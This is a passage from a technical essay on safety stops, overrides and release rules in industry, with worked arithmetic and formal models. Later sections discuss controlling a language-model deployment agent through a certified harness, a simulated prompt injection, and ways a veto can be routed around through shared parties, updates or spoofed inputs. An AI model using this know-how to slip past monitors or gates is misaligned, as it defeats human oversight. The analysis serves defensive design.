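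NASA's rule concerns slower decisions, such as whether to fly with a part that gave odd test results. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended an independent technical authority. The agency now gives this role to engineers, safety specialists and medical officers who do not depend on the programme manager for their funding or position. Under NASA's procedural requirements for space flight programmes, NPR 7120.5, a manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority. If the risk is to people, those people or their representative must also consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk.

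At NASA, a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dispute can rise level by level to the Administrator's office.

NASA prefers to settle a dissent before the action goes ahead, but the manager may "proceed at risk" during the appeal after informing the next level up. Little may be lost if the action is a test that engineers can repeat, but once the engines light for a launch, the Administrator's decision on the appeal comes too late to stop it.

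### Two tests for release

The table sets out the main provisions of the six rules.

| Rule | Who stops | Who releases | Test for release | Record | Timing of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore work, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931 | Anyone, including contractors | The person with ultimate work authority | The imminent danger "does not exist or no longer exists" | The decision to resume, in writing | As soon as practicable |
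| California refineries, 8 CCR 5189.1 | The qualified operator in charge of the unit. Anyone may recommend a shutdown or refuse a dangerous task | No named person | A safety review confirms that equipment and procedures are ready | The shutdown, and any recommendation to shut down | No time set |
| Lockout, 29 CFR 1910.147 | The employee servicing the machine | The same employee, or the employer under a set procedure if that employee is absent | Machine intact, tools removed, people clear | The owner's identity on the lock. No entry for each removal | While the lock is on |
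| Nuclear emergencies, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The licence, through limits already in force | At least a licensed senior operator | The public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the licence is apparent | Notice and written report to the NRC | Within one hour, then within 60 days |
| British train protection | The equipment on the train and track | The signaller | The signaller's agreement, under the Rule Book | The driver's report to the signaller | Before the train moves on |
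| NASA technical authority, NPR 7120.5 | A technical authority that withholds agreement. Anyone may dissent | Managers at successively higher levels | The risk is acceptable to the technical authority, the manager and those exposed | Both positions with reasons, and the decision | Before the action where possible |

The fourth column contains two tests for release. One requires the releasing authority to find that the danger is gone. The other allows the authority to accept a remaining danger or breach of a limit for a stated reason.

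The offshore rule and the lockout standard allow release for only one reason, that the danger is gone. The holder of ultimate work authority cannot lawfully decide that an imminent danger is worth accepting, and a plant manager cannot remove a technician's lock because a batch is late. The exception for removing an absent worker's lock applies the same test, since the employer must first establish that the person the lock protected is not on site.

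California's restart review lists conditions that the refinery must confirm and has no provision for starting with one of them unmet. It is less direct than the offshore test because the list covers the general readiness of the plant. It does not require the reviewers to go back to the operator who shut the unit down and establish that the hazard that led to the shutdown has gone.

The nuclear and NASA rules allow release while the danger is present, but for different purposes. A senior nuclear operator may break a limit only to protect the public, so they may accept one danger only to avoid another. NASA's managers may accept a risk because the mission is worth it. The British duty to contact the signaller does not by itself fit either description, because it specifies only who must agree. The Rule Book's other instructions determine what the signaller must establish before letting the train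 go on.

These tests do not quite match the difference between a reset and an override. The words "does not exist" in the offshore rule cover a false hold. If the batch reactor's supervisor finds the second pump running and releases the feed increase despite the faulty sensor, the release is an override, but it would pass the offshore test because that test depends on whether there is danger, not on the signal.

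If the pump really is down, the supervisor may still want to release the increase because the cooling water is unusually cold that night. An offshore-style rule would forbid the release if the shortfall in spare cooling counted as an imminent danger. The other kind of rule could permit it if the plant had agreed to accept unusually cold water as a reason.

A rule that allows release only on a finding that the danger is gone is simple to state, and it doesn't let the releasing authority trade safety against output. Its weakness is that a supervisor who may not accept a danger can still conclude that there is none, or that it isn't imminent, and the form will look the same as after a sound inspection. A measured limit, such as the reactor's 15 per cent of spare cooling, leaves less room for this than a word such as "imminent", but somebody has to choose the number in advance, and many offshore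 dangers have no gauge to measure them.

Allowing someone to accept a danger makes the trade-off visible, but the reasons they may give need to be limited. California's refinery rule sets such a limit in another part, which covers recommendations from teams that analyse hazards or investigate incidents. An employer may reject a recommendation only by demonstrating in writing that the analysis contains material factual errors, that the recommendation is not relevant to process safety, or that it is infeasible. Cost may count towards infeasibility but cannot be the only ground. The employer must also send the rejection to the team members on site for comment, record their written comments and document its final decision.

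Two of these reasons amount to a claim that the recommendation was mistaken. An employer that cites infeasibility may decline the proposed remedy even if the hazard is real. The rule still requires the employer to correct process safety hazards promptly, with interim safeguards until a permanent correction is in place.

The same rule requires much less of an operator who rejects a worker's recommendation to shut down a unit. The refinery must document the recommendation, but no clause requires the operator to record a reason for keeping the unit running. A worker can get a written answer by submitting a written hazard report, but the employer has 30 days to respond. The worker therefore has a weaker right to an explanation than the team, even though the worker's recommendation concerns a process that is running now and the team's concerns changes that may take months. The drafters may have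 wanted to spare operators paperwork during an emergency, but they could have let operators record the reason afterward, as the NRC does with its written report.

### What goes on record, and when

The offshore rules require the company to document the decision to resume work, but their stop-work section does not require a record of the stop. In California, the refinery must document the shutdown, but the rule does not expressly require a written decision to restart. An investigator would need both records to match each stop with its release. Neither rule requires a record when a worker simply refuses a task, although a cluster of refusals on one unit would be worth knowing about.

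The stated reason also has a different use under each test. If the danger must be gone, the ground for release is always the same, so a useful entry gives the evidence that the danger is gone. The offshore rule does not require this evidence. It requires a written decision but leaves the contents to the company, so "safe to resume" and a signature could satisfy the text. If the releasing authority may accept the danger, the stated reason is the justification for accepting it, and a reviewer cannot tell without it whether the release was permissible. NASA's dissent procedure provides the fullest record of reasons of the six, with agreed facts and opposing arguments.

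The retention period for records limits how far back anyone can look for patterns. Offshore companies must keep their safety-management records for six years unless the regulation sets another period. The regulation sets a two-year period for stop-work training and review records only, so the six-year period appears to cover records of decisions to resume work.

Outside auditors can use these records to check whether practice follows the rule. Each offshore company must have an accredited firm audit its safety programme every three years. The audit team's leader may have no affiliation with the company, though other members may be its employees, and the report goes to BSEE. California also requires a compliance audit every three years, in consultation with experienced operators, but the refinery may conduct it. Auditors can verify that workers received their stop-work training and that the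 forms exist. They have more difficulty verifying that workers can stop a job "without fear of reprisal", because a worker who was afraid to stop one files no form. California law forbids employers to dismiss a worker for refusing work that breaches safety standards and creates a real and apparent hazard, and lets the worker sue for lost wages, but that remedy also covers only workers who have refused.

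The six rules also differ in whether the written record comes before or after the release. The NRC requires the senior operator's approval before the action and the paperwork afterwards, since a written justification could take longer than the emergency allows. NASA's disputes usually leave time to write first, and a manager who reads the opposing case before deciding can still change course. The offshore rule's wording, "as soon as practicable," permits either order. The person with ultimate work authority may restart the job and record the decision hours later, after learning whether anything went wrong.

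## The arithmetic of false holds, overrides and bypasses

The rules on release do not settle how likely harm must be to justify the cost of a hold, or how much danger a senior person lets through by releasing holds. Both can be calculated once the numbers are available. The batch reactor figures below are illustrative, chosen to make the sums easy rather than measured at a plant.

### When a hold is worth its cost

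Let p be the probability that a feed increase is unsafe, H the average loss if an unsafe increase goes ahead, and S the cost of stopping a safe one. Letting the increase through costs p × H on average. Holding it costs (1 − p) × S, because the hold is needless only if the increase was safe. The hold is the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

p > S / (S + H)

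If a batch that finishes an hour late costs $1,000 and a burst vessel costs $999,000, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,000,000, so the safety agent should hold any increase with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of bursting the vessel. The agent uses the reactor's limit of 15 per cent spare cooling in place of this probability because it can calculate spare cooling but cannot directly measure the chance of an accident.

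Physicians use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes this medical version to Pauker and Kassirer. Treatment takes the place of the hold, H is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and S is the harm of treating someone who doesn't.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a third choice, a diagnostic test with risks of its own, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, where the test is worth its risk, and treats without testing above the upper one. A hold at the reactor often gives time for such a test, because the supervisor can send someone to look at the pump and decide afterwards.

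So far the formula assumes that stopping does no harm apart from the delay. That is nearly true of holding a feed increase, but not of shutting down the whole reactor. Let K be the average harm that the stop itself causes, whether or not the action was safe. The threshold becomes:

p > (S + K) / (S + H)

Suppose a full shutdown has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $999,000 accident. K is then $9,990, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. If K is larger than H, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, so stopping is never justified, however likely the danger is.

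A stop may also prevent only part of the harm, as when liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting after the feed valve closes. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a formula for the equivalent case in medicine, where a treatment removes only a fraction of the risk and can harm anyone who receives it. For the shutdown, H in the threshold counts only the loss that stopping prevents. If stopping prevents half the loss, the threshold doubles to about 2.2 per cent.

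The same medical formula includes a weight for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the disease. People at a plant may also weigh their losses differently. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output might count each dollar of delay as ten, which raises the threshold for holding a feed increase from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. That supervisor would release increases nearly ten times as dangerous as those acceptable under the plant's own figures.

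### Why most holds can be false

Suppose the control software proposes 10,000 changes, of which 100 (1 per cent) are unsafe. The safety agent holds 95 per cent of the unsafe changes and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore holds 95 unsafe changes, misses 5, and holds 198 of the 9,900 safe changes. About two in three of its 293 holds are false.

The agent wrongly holds very few of the safe changes, but there are 99 safe changes for every unsafe one. The share of holds that are false therefore depends heavily on how many proposals are unsafe, even if the agent's accuracy stays the same.

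| Unsafe share of 10,000 changes | True holds | False holds | Share of holds that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 950 | 180 | 16 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 | 198 | 68 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.5 | 200 | 95 per cent |

Better control software can make the safety agent look worse to its supervisor. If programmers cut the share of unsafe proposals from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, nearly every hold would be false, even though the agent had not changed.

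A high share of false holds does not show that the agent holds too many changes. With 1 per cent of changes unsafe, each hold has about a 32 per cent chance of being true, far above the 0.1 per cent threshold. By that threshold, the agent would be right to hold a change even if 99 holds in 100 were false. But the formula counts only the delay each one causes and leaves out how a long run of false holds affects the judgment of the person who has to release them.

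### What a senior reviewer changes

A senior reviewer now examines all 293 holds, and any hold that the reviewer does not release stays in force. The reviewer releases 90 per cent of the false holds but also 10 per cent of the true ones. About 20 safe changes stay blocked, instead of 198. However, 9.5 unsafe changes join the 5 that the agent missed, so 14.5 go ahead instead of 5. (The half is an average over many sets of 10,000.)

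The reviewer has released 178 safe changes and 9.5 unsafe ones. This is worthwhile only if an unsafe change does less than about 19 times as much harm as a needless block. With the figures above, it does 999 times as much, so the plant would do better to allow no releases.

The answer changes if H accounts for the reactor's other protection. If the high-pressure trip prevents 99 of every 100 accidents that unsafe changes would otherwise cause, the average loss from an unsafe change falls to $9,990, about ten times S, ignoring the cost of the trip itself. The reviewer is then worth having.

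About 5 per cent of the changes that the reviewer releases are unsafe, compared with 1 per cent of all proposals, because the agent had already picked them out as suspicious.

Suppose that after months of mostly false holds, the reviewer checks less carefully and releases 60 per cent of the true holds. That lets through 57 unsafe changes, and the 5 that the agent missed bring the total to 62. The agent still detects 95 of every 100 unsafe changes, but the agent and reviewer together stop only 38.

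The proportion of holds that the reviewer releases is a poor indicator of how many unsafe changes go ahead. It rises from 64 to 80 per cent while the number of unsafe releases rises sixfold. Someone who released 64 per cent of holds at random would have the same release rate as the careful reviewer but let about 66 unsafe changes go ahead. Measured override rates have the same weakness unless somebody also determines which overrides were sound.

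### When the reviewer and the agent share information

These sums assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's, so the reviewer is equally likely to recognise a false hold whatever caused it. Suppose that half of the 198 false holds come from a faulty pump sensor, and the reviewer judges them from a screen showing the same sensor's reading. The reviewer upholds all 99 of those and releases 90 per cent of the rest, so about 109 safe changes stay blocked instead of 20. The reviewer could solve this problem by inspecting the pump in person, but appointing someone more senior to read the same screen would not help.

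Shared information can also reduce unsafe releases, since a reading that led the agent to hold a change will worry the reviewer too. A reviewer who always agreed with the agent would leave the totals at 5 and 198, the same as with no review. Such agreement has worse consequences where a plant relies on a second person to catch what the agent missed.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains that unanimity is the more conservative rule because a project has to be better to pass.

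The reactor's channel is a polyarchy, even though the reviewer outranks the agent, because a change goes ahead if either the agent passes it or the reviewer releases it. It would be a hierarchy only if the plant required both approvals for every change. In the table, the reviewer is assumed to approve 10 per cent of unsafe changes and 90 per cent of safe ones under either arrangement, independently of the agent except in the last row.

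| Arrangement | Unsafe changes that go ahead | Safe changes blocked | Changes the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 5 | 198 | None |
| Polyarchy: either may approve | 14.5 | 20 | 293 |
| Hierarchy: both must approve | 0.5 | 1,168 | 9,707 |
| Either arrangement, if the reviewer copies the agent | 5 | 198 | 293 or 9,707 |

The hierarchy looks very safe only if the reviewer catches nine-tenths of the 5 unsafe changes the agent misses, which leaves 0.5. If the reviewer relies on the agent's reading, all 5 go ahead, ten times as many as expected. The hierarchy also requires much more work and blocks many more changes.

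Giving many people the power to stop an action also creates a hierarchy, since the action proceeds only if none of them objects. If ten people each independently stop 2 per cent of safe actions, together they stop about 18 per cent. A senior person who can release those stops turns the last step back into a polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

In principle, a large enough group of fallible people could decide almost perfectly. Sah (1991) compares such groups to machines made of unreliable parts. Moore and Shannon proved that these machines can be completely reliable with enough parts, suitably arranged, but Sah objects that this would require infinitely many parts, and therefore infinite cost.

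When reviewers' errors are correlated, adding more reviewers reduces mistakes only up to a limit. The preprint *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. A polyarchy then rescues fewer good proposals as its members' errors become more correlated, and a committee whose errors are almost perfectly correlated performs like a single member. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the preprint's formula gives an error rate of about 14 per cent for a majority vote among an unlimited number of members, compared with 20 per cent for one member alone.

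A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some software. Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Openly available models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote.

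They also tried different rules for how many approvals to require. Setting the number according to how serious each kind of error is, instead of always requiring a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent. Allowing for shared errors as well brought the reduction to about 16 per cent. The test cases were standard benchmark items with known answers, so the correlations between a plant's software and its supervisors could be quite different.

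A plant's log may not show whether the reviewer's agreement is informative. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a company preprint, models human review of AI agents' work. In one two-participant case, the visible record was the same whether the participants shared errors or one copied the other. Blind review can distinguish the two explanations. If the reactor's reviewer had to record a judgment before seeing the agent's, the reviewer could not copy it, but a faulty sensor they both relied on would still mislead them.

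### Time in bypass

A demand on the high-pressure trip is an occasion when the pressure actually reaches 4 bar. Suppose the trip fails on 1 per cent of demands, and staff bypass the whole trip for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. One demand in a hundred then arrives while the trip is out of service, and the trip fails on 1 per cent of the other 99. In total, dangerous pressure gets past the trip on 1.99 per cent of demands, about twice as often as it would without the bypass.

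Plant staff can miss this effect because the usual reliability calculation may leave out time spent out of service. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), for example, treats test duration as negligible and omits it from the calculation.

The more reliable the trip, the more a bypass matters. A trip that normally fails on one demand in a thousand fails on about 1.1 per cent of demands if it is bypassed for the same 88 hours, eleven times as often. A single bypass of 72 hours, the limit Kenexis traced to weekend staffing, is 0.8 per cent of a year. The repair of transmitter B took four and a half hours and left two transmitters able to trip the feed, so the trip as a whole was never out of service.

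The sum is also correct only if demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. If staff tend to bypass the trip during start-ups and disturbances, when the pressure is three times as likely to reach the limit, the trip fails on almost 4 per cent of demands. A compensating measure, such as an operator at the shutdown button during bypasses who acts in time on nine occasions out of ten, would reduce the original 2 per cent to about 1.1.

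IEC's 2003 guidance advises plants to review periodically whether their assumed failure and demand rates match experience. A plant could check its hours in bypass at the same review, since the bypass forms record when each bypass began and ended.

Bypass time also affects the senior reviewer's value. When the trip fails on 1 per cent of demands, an unsafe change costs about ten times as much as a needless block. At 2 per cent, it costs about 20 times as much, just past the break-even point of 19, so the same decisions by the reviewer would now cost the plant slightly more than the releases save.

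### Voting and spurious trips

In a safety instrumented system, the equivalent of a false hold is a spurious trip, which is a trip without a real demand. IEC 61511 requires plants to specify the highest acceptable spurious trip rate for each safety function. The standard gives no formulae for calculating this rate, according to Ye (2020), who derives a set in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*.

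Suppose each of the reactor's pressure transmitters develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so a single transmitter is out of action 1 per cent of the time. Suppose each transmitter also gives a false high reading once in ten years, which takes 72 hours to repair. Finally, suppose 5 per cent of both kinds of fault have a shared cause, such as a wrong calibration, that affects every transmitter at once. Ye's formulas for missed demands and spurious trips then give these results for the transmitters alone:

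| Arrangement | Missed demands in 10,000 | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 100 | 10 years |
| Two, either of which can trip | 6 | 5 years |
| Two, which must both agree | 200 | About 190 years |
| Three, any two of which can trip | 9 | About 180 years |

With two transmitters, the plant can reduce one type of error only by doubling the other. Adding a third lets it reduce both.

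With three transmitters, shared causes account for more than half of the remaining missed demands and about nine-tenths of the spurious trips. A fourth transmitter of the same type, calibrated by the same technician in the same way, would not remove those causes.

Voting also doesn't help when every sensor detects the same harmless event. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the examples of a fire-detection system responding to sunlight and to a real flame from welding. Three detectors facing the same welder would all vote to trip.

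Designers must also decide how to count a sensor with a detected fault. In the boiler described in *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), a detected fault counts as a vote to trip, so one faulty sensor and one low water-level reading are enough to shut off the gas. This makes spurious trips more likely but reduces missed demands.

Spurious trips can themselves be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Ye warns that people can make mistakes during the extra restarts, and that operators who lose trust in a trip may bypass it.

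Bypasses of that kind could cancel the benefit of a safer design. If either of two transmitters can trip the feed, the pair misses only 6 demands in 10,000 and causes one spurious trip in five years. A plant with 100 such pairs would have a spurious trip about every 18 days. If staff responded by bypassing each pair for 1 per cent of the year, each pair would miss about 106 demands in 10,000, slightly more than a single transmitter that nobody bypassed.

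## Formal models of veto, release and return to service

The calculations above assume that an increase reaches the feed valve only if the safety agent passes it or the reviewer releases it, that the batch can still finish under the agent's rules, and that somebody is available to end each hold. Engineers can check these assumptions with a formal model, which describes a system precisely enough to prove what can and cannot happen in it. The proof applies to the real plant only as far as the model matches the plant.

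### Who can make the action happen?

In their unreviewed preprint, Wu and colleagues list every route by which one concrete action could come about, and the parties each route needs. A party is everything that one person, team or intruder could control together because it shares administration, software updates, keys or ownership. If Req(w) is the set of parties that route w needs, a coalition X is sufficient when Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w. A sufficient coalition is minimal when no smaller part of it is sufficient.

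The safety agent's rule forbids raising the feed to 500 kilograms an hour while one cooling pump is down, so an ordinary request to do so fails. But suppose there are three other routes to the action.

| Route | Parties it needs |
|---|---|
| The control software requests the increase and the shift supervisor releases the hold | Control software and supervisor |
| The operator types 500 directly into the feed controller | Operator |
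| An engineer lowers the agent's limit from 15 to 5 per cent and the control software requests the increase | Engineer and control software |

None of these sets contains another, so all three are minimal sufficient coalitions. The operator can authorize the release alone, and the engineer and the software can authorize it together without the supervisor. The plant has therefore not reserved the release for the supervisor, since that would require the supervisor to belong to all three coalitions.

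The plant could also send the operator's entries through the safety agent and make any change of limit wait for the supervisor's approval on screen. Every coalition would then nominally include the supervisor. But if the engineer can also reset the supervisor's password, they can log in as the supervisor and approve the change. Wu and colleagues describe the same weakness in a payment system that requires approval from two of three people. A team that can recover all three accounts can supply both approvals. An emergency code that let any operator force an increase through would likewise restore the operator's power to act alone.

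Updates can have the same effect. In the preprint's main worked example, a device produces digital signatures. The party that issues commands ordinarily needs the cooperation of the party that runs the device's final check, but the party that installs updates can load maintenance software that signs without the check. The minimal coalitions that can produce a signature are therefore the commander and checker together, and the updater alone.

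The number of separate programs is therefore a poor measure of independence. If one contractor maintains both the control software and the safety agent through the same remote connection, the engineer and the control software in the table are a single party, which can raise the feed alone.

A veto can also fail while every command still passes through it. The safety agent calculates spare cooling from the pump status and the water temperature. If it receives both from the control software, a fault or an intruder in that software can get any increase accepted without altering the agent. A flow sensor wired directly to the agent would give it one reading that doesn't come from the software. A forced interlock is another example of this failure, because it still receives every command, and an inspector who checked only that would find nothing wrong.

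Wu and colleagues also applied the method to their own company's signing device. A signature normally needs five parties: the Linux computer that sends the requests, the device's two internal controllers, and the user and an online service, which each sign the request. But the computer can replace the certificates the device uses to recognise those two signatures, and then provide both itself. A signature then needs only the computer and the two controllers. The preprint does not establish whether the finished product has other routes to a signature.

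That result came from inspecting real code, which makes it more persuasive than the preprint's other cases, which the company constructed to show that the method distinguishes between arrangements. The company did not record how much work an analysis takes.

The analysis requires a complete list of routes. If nobody at the reactor mentions the hand-operated line around the feed valve, the result will be wrong even if the rest is careful. The analysis also doesn't account for how likely a coalition is to misuse its power. Three colleagues who agree to whatever the others propose may be more likely to do so than one trusted engineer.

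### Can the work still finish?

A safety agent that held every command would block every unsafe increase, but no batch would ever finish. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham published the theory of supervisory control of discrete-event systems, which can be used to find the least restrictive rule that prevents the danger and still lets the work finish. The theory describes a plant as a set of states joined by events. Ramadge and Wonham call the program that applies the rule a supervisor, but here it is called a gate to avoid confusion with the shift supervisor.

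The gate can disable some events, such as a feed increase, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a pump failure. Engineers mark certain states as forbidden and others as finished. A gate is safe if the events it allows never lead to a forbidden state. It is nonblocking if the work can still finish from every state the plant can reach under the gate's control. A maximally permissive gate allows everything that any other safe, nonblocking gate would allow.

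Suppose the reactor's engineers forbid feeding at 500 kilograms an hour with only one pump running. The model has four working states (400 or 500 kilograms an hour, with one pump or two) and a finished-batch state. The calculation removes the forbidden state, then any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. A pump can fail at any time, so feeding at 500 with two pumps is also removed. The gate must therefore block every increase, even when both pumps are running.

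The safety agent's 15 per cent rule would allow that increase because it is based only on the pumps running now. Under the stricter requirement, every safe gate must refuse the increase, so a better rule would not help. The engineers would have to change the plant, for example by fitting an interlock that cuts the feed to 400 the moment a pump stops. A pump failure would then lead to a permitted state, and the gate could allow the increase.

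Blocking is easy to overlook because each rule may be sensible by itself. Suppose one rule forbids resetting the trip while any transmitter is in bypass. Another keeps a transmitter in bypass until a technician has compared its reading with the others during feeding. If the reactor trips while transmitter B is in bypass, feeding cannot restart until B returns to service, which requires a comparison during feeding. The calculation therefore also removes every state from which the work cannot finish. It alternates this step with the check for uncontrollable events until neither removes any more states. If the starting state is removed, no safe, nonblocking gate exists.

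*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to a language-model agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, has it tested and scanned, gets a human's approval and deploys it. A harness between the model and its tools tracks these steps with a Petri net, a diagram of places that hold marks. An action can occur only if the marks it needs are present, and it may use them up.

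A human approval adds one mark, and a deployment uses it up, so the approval can't be reused the way software can reread an ordinary "approved" flag. At the reactor, the shift supervisor's release would add a mark that one feed increase uses up, so the control software could not reuse last night's release tonight. The harness carries out a request only if the request names a known action, a validator accepts its details, the necessary marks are present and the gate permits it.

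In this model the forbidden state is a release that goes live during a freeze, when an incident has suspended all releases. Gu and Zhu first assumed that a rollout completes by itself once started. An incident could then arrive before the rollout completed, so a gate could be safe only by refusing every deployment. The reactor model had the same problem with its failing pump. They fixed it by splitting the rollout and adding a separate publishing step that the gate can refuse. The new model has 32 states, two of them forbidden. The gate can use all of the other 30, and the agent can deploy.

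In the version without the publishing step, the gate disabled even the human reviewer's approval, because an approval that could never lead to a deployment would leave the work stuck. Once the model treated human decisions as uncontrollable, no safe, nonblocking gate existed.

#### A refused agent can ask again

In the classical theory, a disabled event does not occur, but a language model whose proposal is refused may propose the same thing again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive safe gate can be a bad choice in that case.

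In their example, the agent can finish directly or pass through a side state that is safe in itself. It requests the side state with probability a. There, it requests a forbidden action with probability b and otherwise leaves and finishes. Under the most permissive gate, which admits the agent to the side state, the job takes an average of 1 + a / (1 − b) requests. Under a stricter gate that refuses the side state, it takes an average of 1 / (1 − a). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, the averages are 51 requests under the permissive gate and 2 under the stricter one.

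Something similar could happen at the reactor with one pump down. An increase to 450 kilograms an hour might leave enough spare cooling, but the control software might then keep requesting 500. The shift supervisor would then have to handle a long run of holds that refusing the increase to 450 would have prevented.

Gu and Zhu use an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action to calculate the gate with the fewest expected refusals or model runs. This gate refuses a safe action when admitting it would lead to more of them in the long run than refusing it. Because the gate only removes options from one that is already safe, a wrong estimate can make it wasteful but not unsafe. If the true frequencies in the example were 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b, the stricter gate would need 100 requests and the permissive one 2.

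The software agent is a more practical case. Its tests and security scan can run in either order, but the model's agent tends to request deployment after the tests and before the scan. If the probability of this early request is above 43/60, or about 72 per cent, the lowest-cost gate makes the scan run first. At 90 per cent, early requests add about 4.4 refusals to each job under the most permissive gate and 1.2 under the lowest-cost gate. At 98 per cent, they add about 24.4 and 1.2.

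Gu and Zhu also simulated prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They raised the chance of an injected "deploy now" from zero to one half, running 10,000 jobs at each setting. The harness allowed no unapproved deployment and completed every job, but it refused about 1.5 harmless but premature requests per job. With a simulated classifier that blocked most injected requests, about 15 per cent of jobs ended in an unapproved deployment even without injection, because the classifier did not stop the agent's own premature requests.

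In this test, a script played the agent and took the next correct step after each refusal. The zero follows from the design, since a deployment without an approval lacks a required mark. The test therefore shows that the simulated rule behaves as intended. It does not show how a real language model would respond to the refusals. Such a model might repeat itself, adapt or give up.

The proof of safety assumes that the model starts in the same state as the real system, that each real step changes the model correctly, that the forbidden states cover everything unsafe, and that no action or outside event bypasses the harness. At the reactor, an unreported pump failure would violate the last assumption, as would an operator typing 500 directly into the feed controller. Coalition analysis can find such a route without running the system, but measuring how often actions bypass the harness requires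 tests of working agent frameworks.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the gate does not check the contents of a permitted action, so a person could approve a patch that contains a back door. The results on cost also assume that the agent never learns which actions the gate would allow. Explaining each refusal in full would help an honest agent propose something acceptable, but it would also help an attacker who had taken over the agent work out what the gate allows.

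### When can control return automatically?

A person can review a feed increase, but a robot's controller may issue several commands a second, too many for a person to review each one. Engineers therefore also build systems that stop an untrusted controller and later return control to it without human approval. This approach is called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a leading form, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

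Simplex has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance. Switching to the fallback amounts to a hold on everything the advanced controller proposes, and switching back automatically releases that hold.

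The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a safe set in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely, starting from any state in the set. A common rule is to shrink this set by the maximum distance the system can move between two checks, and to switch to the fallback when the system leaves the smaller set.

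Suppose the reactor's fallback controller feeds slowly with full cooling, and can bring the temperature down from any point up to 90 °C. The decision module checks every two minutes, and the advanced controller can heat the vessel by at most 1 °C a minute. The temperature can therefore rise by up to 2 °C between checks, so the module switches to the fallback at 88 °C. The trip at 95 °C remains as a backup.

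Now suppose control returns as soon as a check finds the temperature below 88 °C. A faulty advanced controller heats the vessel by 1 °C a minute, and the fallback cools it by 0.5 °C a minute. The advanced controller runs for two minutes, the fallback for four, and the cycle repeats, so control switches 20 times an hour. If control returns only below 82 °C, a cycle takes 24 minutes and control switches five times an hour.

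The other common remedy is a minimum waiting time, which control engineers call a dwell time. If the fallback must run for at least half an hour, control can return no more than twice an hour. The wait also lets the effects of the last switch die away, which matters because two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable by alternating too quickly. A plant can require both the lower temperature and the wait.

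Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, give the condition for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path on a pavement. The advanced controller, which has learned by trial and error, may steer only if

x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t₀ + T

Here x′ is the robot's predicted state one step ahead under that controller, S is the set of safe states from which the fallback can recover, t₀ is the time of the last switch to the fallback, and T is the waiting time. In every other case the fallback steers. The robot stayed safe in simulations, and preliminary field tests supported this result. Its performance was comparable to that of established controllers.

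Calculating S is the difficult part. If the calculated set is too large, the switch may come too late, and if it is too small, the decision module stops the advanced controller needlessly, which is a false hold. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that calculates parts of the set in advance and assembles them to suit the robot's current situation. The robot can also choose among several fallback controllers. In simulation and on a physical robot, the system remained safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose advanced controller had learned by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

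The same researchers review alternatives that avoid a complete change of controller. A safety filter makes the smallest correction that keeps each command safe, but near the limit it can switch its corrections on and off rapidly and wear out the equipment. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the fallback as danger approaches, but the commands can cancel out. At the reactor, one controller's command to raise the feed could offset the other's command to cut it, leaving the rate unchanged while the temperature climbs.

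None of these return conditions addresses the cause of the switch. A low temperature and a half-hour wait show only that the reactor is stable under the fallback. If nobody has repaired the advanced controller or the pump, the same fault may drive the temperature up again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the fallback in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently. Their design retrains the advanced controller after it proposes an unsafe action, and they demonstrated it on a simulated ground rover and an artificial pancreas. A plant without such retraining could allow one automatic return per shift and, after a second switch, leave the fallback in control until someone has found the cause.

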